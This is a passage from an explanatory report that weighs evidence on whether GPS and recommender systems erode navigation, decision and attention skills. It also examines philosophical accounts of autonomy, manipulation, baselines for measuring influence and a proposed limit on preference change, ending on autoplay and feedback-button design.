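People who get lost easily have a good reason to use GPS. If ten good navigators use it for one hour a week and ten poor navigators use it for five hours, GPS use will correlate with poor navigation even if it has no effect on anyone's skill.

Dahmani and Bohbot reasoned that people who used GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction would rate it as poor. But people's ratings had almost no correlation with their lifetime GPS hours (0.07) or with how often they relied on GPS (−0.01). The researchers concluded that GPS use probably caused the poorer performance.

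This argument works only if people know how well they navigate, and the study's results cast doubt on that. Self-ratings did not predict performance in the eight-path maze. In the 12-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes after the computer re-paired the paths. A poor navigator might therefore use GPS heavily after getting lost a few times and still report a good sense of direction.

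In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rated sense of direction was 0.29, with a confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.98. This interval is so wide that it is compatible with almost any relationship between the two.

A lifelong difference in ability could explain why heavy GPS users score lower, but it doesn't explain well why their scores changed less favourably over the three-year follow-up. But something else might have changed in those years. For example, someone who took a job across town might drive unfamiliar routes with GPS every day and also be too tired to concentrate on a maze. Dahmani and Bohbot "caution against any strong conclusions".

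*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of a tiny sample but could not establish cause and effect. It surveyed 249 people and gave 61 of them an objective test. They followed set routes around a virtual campus to learn where eight buildings stood, then pointed from each building towards the others and placed all eight on a blank map. People who felt a greater need for GPS tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.34). Those who used turn-by-turn directions more often also tended to do worse, but this correlation was weaker (−0.23) and could be due to chance.

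How much people feel they need GPS is closer to a measure of their confidence than a record of their use, and this feeling may result from poor navigation as easily as cause it. Topete and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which causes the other, and that both could be true. A person who lacks confidence may use GPS more, practise less, and become even less confident.

Their survey also suggests that many people use navigation apps much as Priya does. On a scale from 0 (never) to 2 (often or always), people averaged 1.21 for checking journey times and traffic and 0.96 for turn-by-turn directions. They used every function less in places they knew better, whether or not they thought they had a good sense of direction. Drivers can't get traffic reports from a mental map, so checking them takes away little practice at finding the way.

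Topete and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Ishikawa that comes closer to ruling out reverse causation. People who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered the layout of routes less well, even after Ishikawa controlled for their self-rated sense of direction and their ability to mentally rotate shapes. But the navigation test had only three trials, so each person's score was unreliable.

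### Knowledge, confidence and wayfinding

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviews 23 studies and combines the results of 18 in a meta-analysis. It distinguishes three things that other writers often treat as one.

| What the studies measured | Typical task | Average correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment | Pointing to places or drawing a map | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
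| Sense of direction | Rating oneself on a questionnaire | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | Reaching a destination | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

Eight of the nine experiments on wayfinding measured performance while people were using GPS. The average result, that GPS users can reach a destination as well as anyone else, is therefore weak evidence that they can do so without it. The confidence interval is also so wide that the average is not very informative.

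The exception is an experiment that Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) reported in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. It has the before-and-after design that most of the others lack. Seventeen of the 33 participants used glasses with built-in GPS guidance for three months, around three hours a week according to Miola and colleagues. Afterwards, the researchers found no effect on wayfinding or on judgements of direction. With groups of this size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a large difference, of about one standard deviation, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. Miola and colleagues also judged the study to have a high risk of bias.

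The strongest average correlation in the table is between GPS use and sense of direction, as measured by questionnaires. People who use GPS more have less confidence in their navigation, which may or may not reflect how well they navigate. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of spatial navigation.

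Those drivers probably learned to find their way long before GPS became common. If a few years of GPS use were enough to destroy an established skill, these drivers should show the loss. Their results fit the idea that skills acquired early tend to last, and Topete and colleagues suggest that GPS may do more harm to people who start using it before or while they learn to drive. If so, Omar's case would be more worrying than Nora's, but nobody has directly compared the two kinds of case.

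The correlation between GPS use and knowledge of an environment is based on better measures, but the experiments disagree. Of the six that compared a GPS group with another group, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they did better on at least one task, and two found no difference. In one of the studies that favoured GPS, people could use the device during the test. The studies that asked people about their everyday GPS use all found that heavier users knew less about their environment, but people may use GPS more because they know less. Miola and colleagues rated about two-thirds of all the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

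A trial could settle whether relying on turn-by-turn directions weakens people's ability to find their way. Researchers could randomly assign experienced drivers to give up the directions for a year or to carry on as before, and test everyone at the start and the end in an unfamiliar town with their phones switched off. They would need about 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The main difficulty would be persuading people to go a year without directions.

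### One route, two years later

A related worry is that people who follow an app remember nothing of where they have been. In *Long-Term Landmark and Route Memory Retention* (2024), Kapaj, Hilton and Fabrikant tested this with people who had walked a route of about one kilometre using a mobile map. The map showed buildings at ten junctions as three-dimensional drawings. Two years later, 25 of the original 46 people came back for another test, which they had not been told to expect.

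Participants looked at pictures of 30 buildings, 20 from the route and 10 from elsewhere, and said which they recognised. The scoring allowed for guessing, so nobody could do well by claiming to recognise everything. Recognition had declined since the original test but was still better than chance. Participants also saw the ten buildings from the junctions and said whether the route went left, right or straight on at each. They were correct more often than the one-third expected from guessing, and the researchers detected no decline over the two years.

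A single guided walk can therefore leave memories that last for years. The experiment doesn't show whether guidance weakened those memories, because nobody walked the route without the map. The map's landmarks, which many navigation apps don't display, may have helped people remember. Six people had also returned to the route in the meantime.

*Lost or lasting?*, a fuller account of the two-year study, adds that people who relied more on GPS in daily life had poorer memory for distances. Their reliance did not predict any other decline in memory. Because the study tested several kinds of memory, this one result could easily be a coincidence.

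Forgetting a particular route is also different from losing the ability to remember. Nora might be unable to name a single song from last night's automatic playlist because she had no reason to notice them, but she might still learn a list of song titles as well as she ever did. The only long-term evidence on this from the navigation studies is slight. Dahmani and Bohbot gave their drivers standard tests of memory for words and for a complex drawing, and the scores of the 13 who returned had not changed after three years. The scores give no sign of a general decline, but the tests were included to describe the sample, and 13 people are too few to show that GPS has no effect on memory.

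### Whether people forget how to decide

A navigation app takes over a task with a right answer, while other recommender systems take over part of making a decision. In *The hidden risk of letting AI decide*, the psychologist Joe Árvai argues that people could also lose their skill at making decisions. His argument has four main premises.

He begins by saying that a thoughtful decision requires people to work out what they need to know and look for information that challenges what they already believe. They should then compare several options and be honest about the trade-offs. They shouldn't decide until they have done all this, even though settling the matter would feel good. This is a specialist's advice on how to decide well, and few people would dispute it.

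His next premise is that these steps don't come naturally and require practice. That is plausible, but practice improves a skill most reliably when people find out how well they did. People soon notice when they take a wrong turn, but they may never learn that they overpaid for a phone charger. If years of shopping teach people little about choosing well, they lose little by giving up some of that practice.

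Árvai also argues that AI removes the opportunity to practise, because it presents an answer without showing the reasoning behind it. How far this is true depends on the system. A shopper who sees a page of 20 ranked dishwashers still has plenty to compare. A shopper who gets three suggestions from an assistant has less to compare, and one whose agent places the order has almost nothing.

The last premise is that people will accept the answer, because they like to save mental effort and have decisions made for them. This premise has the best support of the four. In Banker and Khetani's charger experiments, people often chose a visibly worse product when software recommended it. Árvai adds that AI systems learn from people's poor decisions and then repeat them as advice, so neither improves.

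The essay cites no data on whether people who use AI become worse at deciding. The charger experiments don't provide any either, because people chose with the recommendation in front of them and nobody tested them afterwards without it. Rafieian and Zuo compared unaided choices, but their users were simulated and differed only in how well they knew their own tastes.

Árvai may also be describing people losing a skill that many of them never had. He says AI could make people "even less disciplined and skilled", which implies that they are not very good at making decisions now. Someone who spends less time comparing phone chargers might also use that time to think harder about a job offer, as Sam did with his deliveries.

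Researchers could test the prediction directly by having people choose among unfamiliar products unaided, then randomly assigning them to shop with or without an assistant for six months. Both groups would then repeat the test with new products. Each test would include some products that were plainly worse than the others. If the assistant's users picked the worse products more often than before, and the other group did not, the assistant's users would have lost some skill at deciding.

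### Whether people forget how to direct their attention

Schuster and Lazar, philosophers at the Australian National University, make a similar argument about attention. They say that people's attention can be morally better or worse depending on what they notice, how much attention they give it, what kind of attention it is, and why they give it. In their example, a swimmer who sees a small child struggling in shallow water might respond slowly because they are thinking about their lap time, or might respond well but only out of fear of being sued.

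The table sets out the steps of their argument and the support they offer for each.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People can direct their attention well or badly in a moral sense | Philosophical argument and examples |
| Doing it well is a skill that people develop through practice | Comparison with crafts such as repairing bicycles |
| People rely heavily on recommender systems to direct their attention | Estimates of time spent online |
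| These systems often direct attention to the wrong things | Companies' incentives, simulations, and research on which posts spread |
| Relying on these systems makes people worse at directing attention for themselves | Research on other kinds of automation |
| The effect carries over to life offline | No data |

The first two steps of the argument are reasonable even to someone who doubts the rest. Children stare at a person in a wheelchair, and most learn from other people's reactions to be considerate instead. Friends, children and colleagues still give this kind of feedback every day, which is a reason to doubt that recommender systems could eliminate the practice altogether.

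The average internet user spends more than six and a half hours a day online, including about two and a half on social media. Time online is only a rough measure of reliance on recommender systems, because it includes work, messages to friends and searches for something specific.

On the fourth step, Schuster and Lazar point out that companies gain when people engage with a post, whether or not it deserves their attention. They cite simulations in which popular items crowd out others, and research finding that people engage more with posts that provoke moral outrage or other strong moral feelings. This is evidence that feeds can direct attention badly, but it doesn't show that people lose the ability to direct it well.

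The claim about deskilling depends mostly on a comparison with automation at work and on the road. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who supervise automated equipment get less practice, so they are less able to step in when it fails. Drivers of partly automated cars tend to stop watching closely enough to notice a failure, sometimes with fatal results. Schuster and Lazar see no reason why recommender systems should be different.

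Recommender systems are only loosely comparable to other kinds of automation. An equipment operator has a defined task and has usually trained to a known standard, so a decline in skill is fairly easy to recognise and measure, but nobody trains to a standard for reading a feed. The comparison with cars concerns a lapse in attention while the automation is running, and a driver who isn't watching the road may still be able to drive. Chatbots are an even looser comparison, because a chatbot can write a whole letter or essay, while a recommender system finds and ranks what other people have made. A loss of writing skill among chatbot users would therefore be little evidence about people who use a recommender.

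Schuster and Lazar also cite research showing that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted. This research is closer to their subject, but people who are already easily distracted may be more inclined to switch between media. Using several media at once is also different from following recommendations.

They acknowledge that their evidence is "indirect and correlative". They blame this partly on the large platforms, which did not give independent researchers the access needed for better experiments, and argue that companies should not escape responsibility as a result. The lack of access is a fair reason to investigate further, but it does not strengthen the existing evidence.

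In one of their examples, which resembles an unaided test, a person keeps up with a depressed friend only because the friend's posts appear in their feed. When the posts stop appearing, the person nearly forgets that the friend exists. This would show that the person had relied on the feed to remember the friend. To show that the person had lost an ability, a researcher would also need to know that they used to remember their friends without help.

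To measure how well people pick out what deserves their attention, researchers could ask them which friends and causes matter most to them, then give them a long, unranked list of messages that includes a few about those friends and causes. The researchers would count how many of those few people opened, and repeat the test after some of them had spent several months without a ranked feed. This test would use each person's own standard of what deserves attention. It would not measure whether people paid attention for the right reasons, which is closer to the question of autonomy.

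### When a loss matters

Even a proven loss of skill may be a good bargain. People have given up many skills that tools made unnecessary, and the time they saved was worth more to them. A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on:

yearly cost of the loss = times a year the tool fails × extra cost of each failure to someone without the skill

Suppose Nora makes 500 trips a year and her navigation app fails on two of them. Because she has lost the skill of finding her own way, each failure delays her 30 minutes more than it once would have, or an hour a year in total. If the app saves her two minutes on each of the other trips, she gains nearly 17 hours a year.

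The same loss can be far more serious elsewhere. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of Inuit travellers in northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by the wind, snowdrifts and stars. A GPS device may suggest a direct route across dangerous ground. If it breaks down far from home, it can put the traveller's life at risk, which could outweigh any time it saved.

How narrow the skill is also matters. Mental arithmetic is fairly narrow, and calculators are cheap, almost always correct and on every phone. A person who can no longer multiply 17 by 24 in their head loses little as long as they can still tell that an answer of 4,080 must be wrong. That rough sense of size is worth keeping because it lets people catch mistyped numbers.

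Judging what to buy is a much broader skill. Nora needs it to work out what she wants from a dishwasher, to notice when a cheaper one would do, and to recognise when a seller is overcharging her. A recommender system is also less reliable than a calculator, partly because the company behind it may profit when she makes a worse choice. In the UK experiment with simulated headphone shops, people trusted the shop just as often when its ranking favoured expensive products as when it favoured products that matched their preferences.

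Failures of this kind are hard to count because the people affected may not notice them. When a navigation app crashes, Nora knows that she has to find her own way. But when she buys an overpriced dishwasher that a shop recommended, it still arrives on time and works, and she has stopped practising the skill she would need to notice the problem. That might cost her $6 on a phone charger, but it could cost thousands on a mortgage or a pension, and she makes those choices so rarely that she would have little chance to get back into practice.

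## When influence on preferences undermines autonomy

A person is autonomous when they guide their choices by wants and reasons they would accept as their own. This is different from skill. Nora could be very good at choosing music and still want things she would disown if she knew how she came to want them.

A change in preference is not in itself a loss of autonomy. People pick up tastes from others all their lives and are often glad of it. Philosophers disagree about what makes some changes a threat to autonomy, and three imaginary listeners help to show where they disagree:

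- Nora mostly played pop until her music service began to add jazz. After six months she prefers jazz, and she is glad that she found it.
- Tom used to enjoy a dozen genres. The service detected that he rarely skipped slow piano music and played him more and more of it. After two years he prefers it to everything else, and he says he is happy to have found his kind of music.
- Ida opens a video app to watch concerts and usually ends up watching clips of musicians insulting each other. She wishes she didn't want to.

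Suppose Nora's and Tom's rankings of the same familiar music have really changed. Ida's preferences may not have changed, since she might always have been drawn to quarrels.

### Three accounts of autonomy

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch a clip, from second-order desires, such as wishing one didn't want to watch it. On this account, people act autonomously when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who hates his craving but gives in to it. Ida's situation is a milder version of this. Nora and Tom both count as autonomous because each is content with what they want.

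On Frankfurt's account, autonomy depends only on how a person's desires fit together now, so it makes no difference how Tom came by his. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, object that an addict who is happy to be guided by the craving would then count as autonomous, and so might a victim of manipulation.

Second-order desires can themselves be suspect. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't feel that reluctance. If second-order desires always took priority, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance, which Friedman thought implausible. Similarly, Ida may love the clips and disapprove of them only because her friends sneer at them, in which case it isn't obvious that her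 disapproval is more truly hers than her enjoyment. Requiring her to endorse the disapproval as well only raises the same question about that endorsement, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* observes about a similar case.

Other philosophers, including John Christman, therefore add a condition about history. Roughly, a want is a person's own only if they would not reject how they came to have it. Nora would probably accept her history if the service had played her jazz because people with similar habits enjoyed it. If a record company had paid for those recommendations, she might object to how she acquired the taste while still loving the music. Tom is harder to judge. He might be annoyed that the service stopped offering him anything else, or he might not care, but either answer would come from someone whose tastes the service helped to form.

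Colburn proposes a more exact test of a want's history. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and argues that covert influence prevents people from deciding for themselves. An influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment only as long as the person is unaware of it. In one of Colburn's examples, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream and believing they want it because it is delicious. Anyone who learned about the frames would either find their own reason for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving, so the frames would no longer fully explain the desire.

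Tom's taste may well pass this test. If people come to love a style by hearing it often, the process doesn't have to be hidden from them. Tom could learn that two years of piano music made him love it, and that could still be why he loves it. But Colburn presents freedom from covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient, so Tom might still lack independence for some other reason.

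A third account concerns the options available to a person. Joseph Raz wrote that "people should make their own lives" and argued that they need an adequate range of options to do so. Variety matters more here than number. Ten thousand slow piano tracks offer less choice than one album from each of a dozen genres. Tom can still search the whole catalogue, so he has adequate options if being able to search is enough, but he may not if options also have to come to his attention now and then. Ida has plenty of options, including closing the app. Raz treated adequate options as one condition of autonomy among several, so having them does not show that she is autonomous.

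| | Wants what they want to want | Would accept how the want arose | Has adequate options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Probably, unless she objects to the service's motive | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if being able to search is enough |
| Ida | No | Unclear, since she may always have had the want | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about Tom. A survey asking users whether they are happy with their viewing or listening habits would identify Ida's problem but not Tom's, if he has one. To learn more about Tom, a researcher could explain to him how the service had chosen his music, play him a wide variety for a few weeks, and ask him again. If he still preferred slow piano music and didn't mind how he had come to, there would be less reason to doubt that the taste was his own. However, weeks of varied music could also change his taste.

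### Adaptive preferences

Tom's contentment resembles that of the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to what they believe they can get. Elster used the fable to criticise the idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox would seem to do him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them.

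Tom's preference is not adaptive in this sense, because he has never believed that other genres were out of reach. He has stopped hearing them. A closer match would be a fan who, after a licensing dispute removes a folk singer's albums from the service, decides that the singer was overrated.

Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their circumstances. Suppose a dispute makes a singer's albums unavailable, and one fan comes to think less of them as a result. Another fan might miss the albums, accept that they have gone, and set out to develop a taste for other singers. Colburn's test separates the two responses, because the first fan couldn't recognise that the dispute explains the low opinion and still believe that the opinion is based on the music, while the second knows why their tastes are changing.

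Elster's criticism still applies to Tom in one respect. If the service had narrowed his taste and then cited his satisfaction as proof that the narrow selection suited him, the argument would be circular. His satisfaction shows that he likes the selection now, but he might have been just as satisfied with several others.

### Manipulation

In these examples, the service may not have intended to change anyone, so it may not have manipulated them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it.

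Manipulation is less open than persuasion or coercion. Someone who persuades Ida gives her reasons she can assess, and someone who coerces her removes her other acceptable options. In both cases she usually knows what is happening. Lying is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also influence her desires and emotions without creating any false belief.

Many designs fall in between. Susser and colleagues regard nutrition labels as harmless because they help people think about what they are buying. They consider placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative because it relies on diners not noticing, but they add that it may still be justified.

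Susser and colleagues give two reasons why manipulation undermines autonomy. It can lead people towards ends they have not chosen, and it can make them act for reasons that are not their own. The second reason applies even when the result is good. Suppose the service worked out that Nora was lonely on Sunday evenings and played her jazz then because she would be more likely to grow attached to it. She might be glad of the jazz and still have been manipulated. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

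Whether Ida is being manipulated depends largely on intention. If employees of the video company know that she can't resist quarrels when she is tired, and set the app to show her more of them after midnight, they are manipulating her. If the software has merely learned that such clips raise watch time at that hour, it is less clear that anyone is manipulating her. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe two views. On the traditional view, a computer has no aims except those of the people who made it. On the other, a system that pursues a target using a model of its users can count as a goal-directed agent. Ida's difficulty is the same on either view, so someone can lose autonomy in Frankfurt's sense without being manipulated.

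In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. For example, a shopper might buy a record because of a misleading countdown clock, but have wanted it for years for reasons they fully endorse. Klenk and Hancock conclude that researchers need empirical tests to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Susser and colleagues could answer that the clock still interfered with the decision to buy the record that day. The disagreement is partly about whether autonomy belongs to a single decision or to the person as a whole.

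### What twelve seconds of watching reveals

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that a feed can work against its users' second-order desires even if nobody is manipulating them. Brown writes about authenticity, or being true to oneself, and one part of it is Frankfurt's agreement between first- and second-order desires. The argument has three steps:

1. Social media feeds choose what to show mainly by predicting clicks, likes, comments and watch time.
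2. This behaviour is poor evidence of what people want to want.
3. Feeds therefore can't follow users' second-order desires, and they encourage people to act against them.

For the second step, Brown adapts Sen's objection to inferring preferences from choices. Suppose someone scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. The log contains the same twelve seconds whatever the reason. They may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it, or it may have caught their eye although they liked both kinds equally. They may think it was a waste of time and prefer the kind they skipped, or think both kinds are a waste of time and prefer a third. They may have been listening to their spouse, or they may have watched because they hated the video.

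A longer record would rule out some of these explanations. Someone who stopped because their spouse was talking won't stop at the next ten videos of the same kind. But a longer record might not distinguish Ida, who regrets watching quarrels, from a user who loves them, because both could watch equally often for years.

The third step needs more support than the second provides. If behaviour carried no information about second-order desires, a feed might randomly show people sometimes more and sometimes less of what they want to want. Brown's conclusion requires a tendency in one direction. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows how one could arise, because moreish content can lengthen visits while making them worse for the user. But Brown accepts that no real platform ranks by engagement alone, so the argument is strongest for feeds that give watch time heavy weight and for content that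 people find hard to stop watching.

Some evidence suggests that many people are in Ida's position. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. 78% set binding limits without being paid to, and kept them to the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The researchers conclude that people use digital media more than they "would have chosen for themselves in advance". This is evidence of a conflict between people's plans and their behaviour, but recommendations may be only one of its causes.

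The argument also assumes that users have second-order desires about what they watch. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which desires move them a "wanton". Many people are probably like this about small things. Someone who watches a few cooking videos on the bus may have no view on whether they should want to watch them, in which case the feed isn't working against any second-order desire.

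### Parents, shops and radio

One objection is that people's tastes have always come from outside. Parents play their favourite records at home, shops choose which products to display, and radio stations decide which songs people hear. If outside influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept this point. They cite psychological research suggesting that even trivial features of a situation affect choices, and they warn against comparing users with an ideal self that nothing can influence. Brown goes further, arguing that people partly learn who they are from friends and relatives who know them well.

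One reply is that recommender systems can tailor what they show to each of millions of people. A national radio station could also reach millions, but it couldn't adapt the programme to each listener. Susser and colleagues emphasise that digital services can learn one person's weaknesses and adjust what they show in real time. They mention a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

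Another reply is that recommender systems are more opaque than other influences. A radio station plays the same songs to everyone, so a critic can notice that it favours one record label. Only Nora hears her recommendations, and she may have nothing to compare them with. She can also ask a friend why they recommended an album, which she may not be able to do with a recommender system. But parents begin to influence children long before the children can understand or question it. If opacity were enough to undermine autonomy, ordinary upbringing would undermine it more than any feed does.

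The third reply is that parents usually want their children to do well, whereas a music service wants subscribers to stay. Shops also act in their own interest, but their customers know this and can allow for it. A commercial purpose therefore threatens autonomy mainly when people can't tell how it affects what they see. The shoppers who trusted the commercial ranking in the UK headphone experiment could hardly have allowed for its effect on the ranking.

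None of the three differences is enough by itself, but they matter more together. It is hard to defend an influence by comparing it to a parent's when it is tailored to one person's weaknesses, the person can't inspect it, and it serves someone else's interests. Bonicalzi and colleagues reach a similar view, and are most concerned about systems that steer people towards other parties' goals by methods that bypass reflection. Older media could also fail this standard. When record companies secretly paid American disc jockeys to play their songs in the 1950s, listeners had as much reason to complain as Nora would.

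### When filtering helps people govern themselves

Good recommendations can also support autonomy. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that people with limited time and attention may find it easier to act on their own goals when a system filters out irrelevant options. A short list of albums can help Nora express her tastes and lets her weigh the reasons for and against each one.

The strength of this argument depends on what makes an option irrelevant. Suppose Nora wants to become someone who enjoys opera but has skipped every aria so far. A system that predicts her clicks will treat opera as irrelevant and remove it, even though opera matters to her second-order desires. If she had told the system about her ambition and it had considered this, it might have removed some of the pop instead. Both systems would shorten the list, but only the second would help her develop the taste she wants.

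People can also learn about themselves from recommendations. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic". The suggestions led her to ask a question about herself, which she then answered herself. But people who guess wrongly why they are seeing something can draw false conclusions about themselves. In another of Brown's examples, an imaginary progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must still be behaving like a conservative Muslim, so she distances herself from her relatives.

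People's sense of autonomy is an unreliable guide to whether a system is helping or harming them. In *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, André, Carmon and colleagues (2017) review research on the feeling of being in control of one's choices. They suggest that accurate recommendations save people effort and difficult trade-offs but may also make them feel less in control, which can reduce their well-being. This feeling matters in its own right, but people might feel controlled by a service that is doing exactly what they asked, or feel free when a service is controlling them.

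### Compared with what?

To measure how much a recommender system has influenced someone's preferences, a researcher needs a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed under some reference condition. Different baselines can give very different answers. Suppose that when jazz and pop were equally easy to play, Nora would have picked jazz 20% of the time before she started using the service and picks it 60% of the time a year later. The table shows three invented baselines.

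| Baseline | Where her preference for jazz would be now | Influence of the service |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 30% | +30 points |
| Random recommendations | 50% | +10 points |
| Her own plan | 70% | −10 points |

By the first standard, the service has pushed Nora a long way towards jazz. By the last, it has held her back.

Comparing a recommender with no recommender means comparing it with whatever would take its place. Nora would still find music through charts, friends, radio or an alphabetical list, and each would influence her in its own way. A social media feed in chronological order, for example, favours people who post often.

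Random recommendations don't favour any one item, but they reflect whatever is in the catalogue. If the company bought the rights to thousands more pop albums, the baseline would shift towards pop even though nothing about Nora had changed. The baseline is also unrealistic, because hardly anyone chooses music at random. But it is easy to simulate, which helps explain why Carroll and colleagues used it as one of the reference points in the penalty they tested.

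Nora's own plan is the best candidate for a measure of her wishes. Allcott and colleagues used a similar standard when they compared people's phone use with what they would have chosen in advance. But most people have no plan for their taste in music, and those who do may have formed it while using the service. A plan can also be a poor guide to what someone would welcome. If Nora had never intended to like jazz, her new taste would count as a departure from her plan, even though she is delighted with it.

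A baseline also measures influence, not loss of autonomy. Nora's preferences may have moved far from every baseline, and she may still be autonomous on all three accounts. Ida may want exactly what she would have wanted without the app and still wish she didn't want it.

### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit on how far any AI system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline. One of their examples is a recommender system that shows more and more short, fast videos until its users lose patience with longer ones. Let θₜ stand for the person's preferences at time t, π for the way the system chooses its actions, and π₀ for the baseline. The divergence at time t is the distance d between the preferences expected under each:

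Δ(t) = d(expected θₜ under π, expected θₜ under π₀)

The system must then keep within two limits over the whole period from 0 to T:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

B is a budget for total divergence, and δ_max is the most divergence that Kanwal and Tran would allow at any one step. Suppose θₜ is the probability that Nora picks jazz over pop, the baseline probability stays at 0.20, and d is the difference between θₜ and the baseline. Let B be 0.60 and δ_max be 0.20. The table shows the divergence in each of four months under three ways of recommending music, each starting from zero divergence.

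| Effect on Nora's taste | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Within both limits |
| Large but brief | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Breaks the per-step limit |
| Early and lasting | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.72 | Breaks the total limit |

Some consequences of the formulas may be unwelcome. The total counts a lasting change again at every step. If Nora's taste stayed where the gradual method had left it, the total would reach 0.70 in the fifth month and break the limit, even though nothing further had happened to her. Over a long enough period, almost any lasting change in her taste would break the limit, including one she was glad of.

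Kanwal and Tran describe the per-step limit as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline. The early and lasting method moves Nora's preferences by 0.18 in one month and stays within the limit. A method that moved them by only 0.02 a month would exceed it in the eleventh month, when the distance reached 0.22. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each month's preferences with the previous month's.

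Comparing expected preferences can also miss large changes. Suppose the baseline is 0.50, and a system is equally likely to move Nora to 0.10 or to 0.90. Her expected preference is still 0.50, so the divergence is zero, even though the system is certain to change her taste greatly.

Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch. They do not specify how to represent or measure preferences, which distance to use, how large the limits should be, or which baseline to choose. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and might be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. They also accept that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. If Ida's baseline is another year of watching quarrels, a system that helped her stop wanting them would use up the change it is allowed to make in her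 preferences, even though she wanted that change.

The two limits treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so Kanwal and Tran add a separate requirement, which they call reflective endorsement. It uses the person's preferences at the end to judge the whole course of events. Nora's new love of jazz would meet this requirement, but so would Tom's narrowed taste, because he is content with it by the end.

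## Design features that protect or weaken users' control

A company can't apply Kanwal and Tran's limits until somebody works out how to measure preferences. It can change simpler features now, such as whether the next video starts by itself. Such a change might reduce unwanted preference shifts, over-reliance or the loss of skills, but a change that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others.

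### Autoplay and endless feeds

Autoplay starts the next episode or video unless the viewer stops it. An endless feed keeps loading posts as the user scrolls, so there is no natural place to pause. Both continue with the system's choices by default, and the user has to decide to stop. The most direct risk is that people watch or scroll for longer than they would want on reflection. The extra exposure might also shift their tastes, and people who never pick the next video don't practice choosing for themselves.

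In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, autoplay would raise p, the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self before the considered self can act. Suppose Ida opens a video app for concerts and ends up watching quarrels. With the values used earlier for moreish content (v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.75), she watches eight videos per visit, three of them after her considered self has lost interest, and the visit is worth 2 to her considered self. If a pause after each video halved p to 0.375, she would watch only 0.6 videos past that point. The visit would shrink to 5.6 videos and its value would rise to 4.4.

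A pause helps only people who have this conflict. Nora, who plays an album while she cooks, would gain nothing from having to approve each track. An experiment that switched autoplay off and measured only viewing time could not show whether people watched less because they had regained control or because pressing the button was a nuisance. A better experiment would have people try the service with and without autoplay and then require them to choose a setting. Ida might also prefer a compromise, choosing at the start of the evening how many videos to watch before autoplay stops.

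### "Not interested" and "dislike" buttons

Feedback buttons let people reject a recommendation after seeing it. If the system responds to this feedback, the buttons could slow an unwanted shift in preferences by reducing exposure to the content that causes it.

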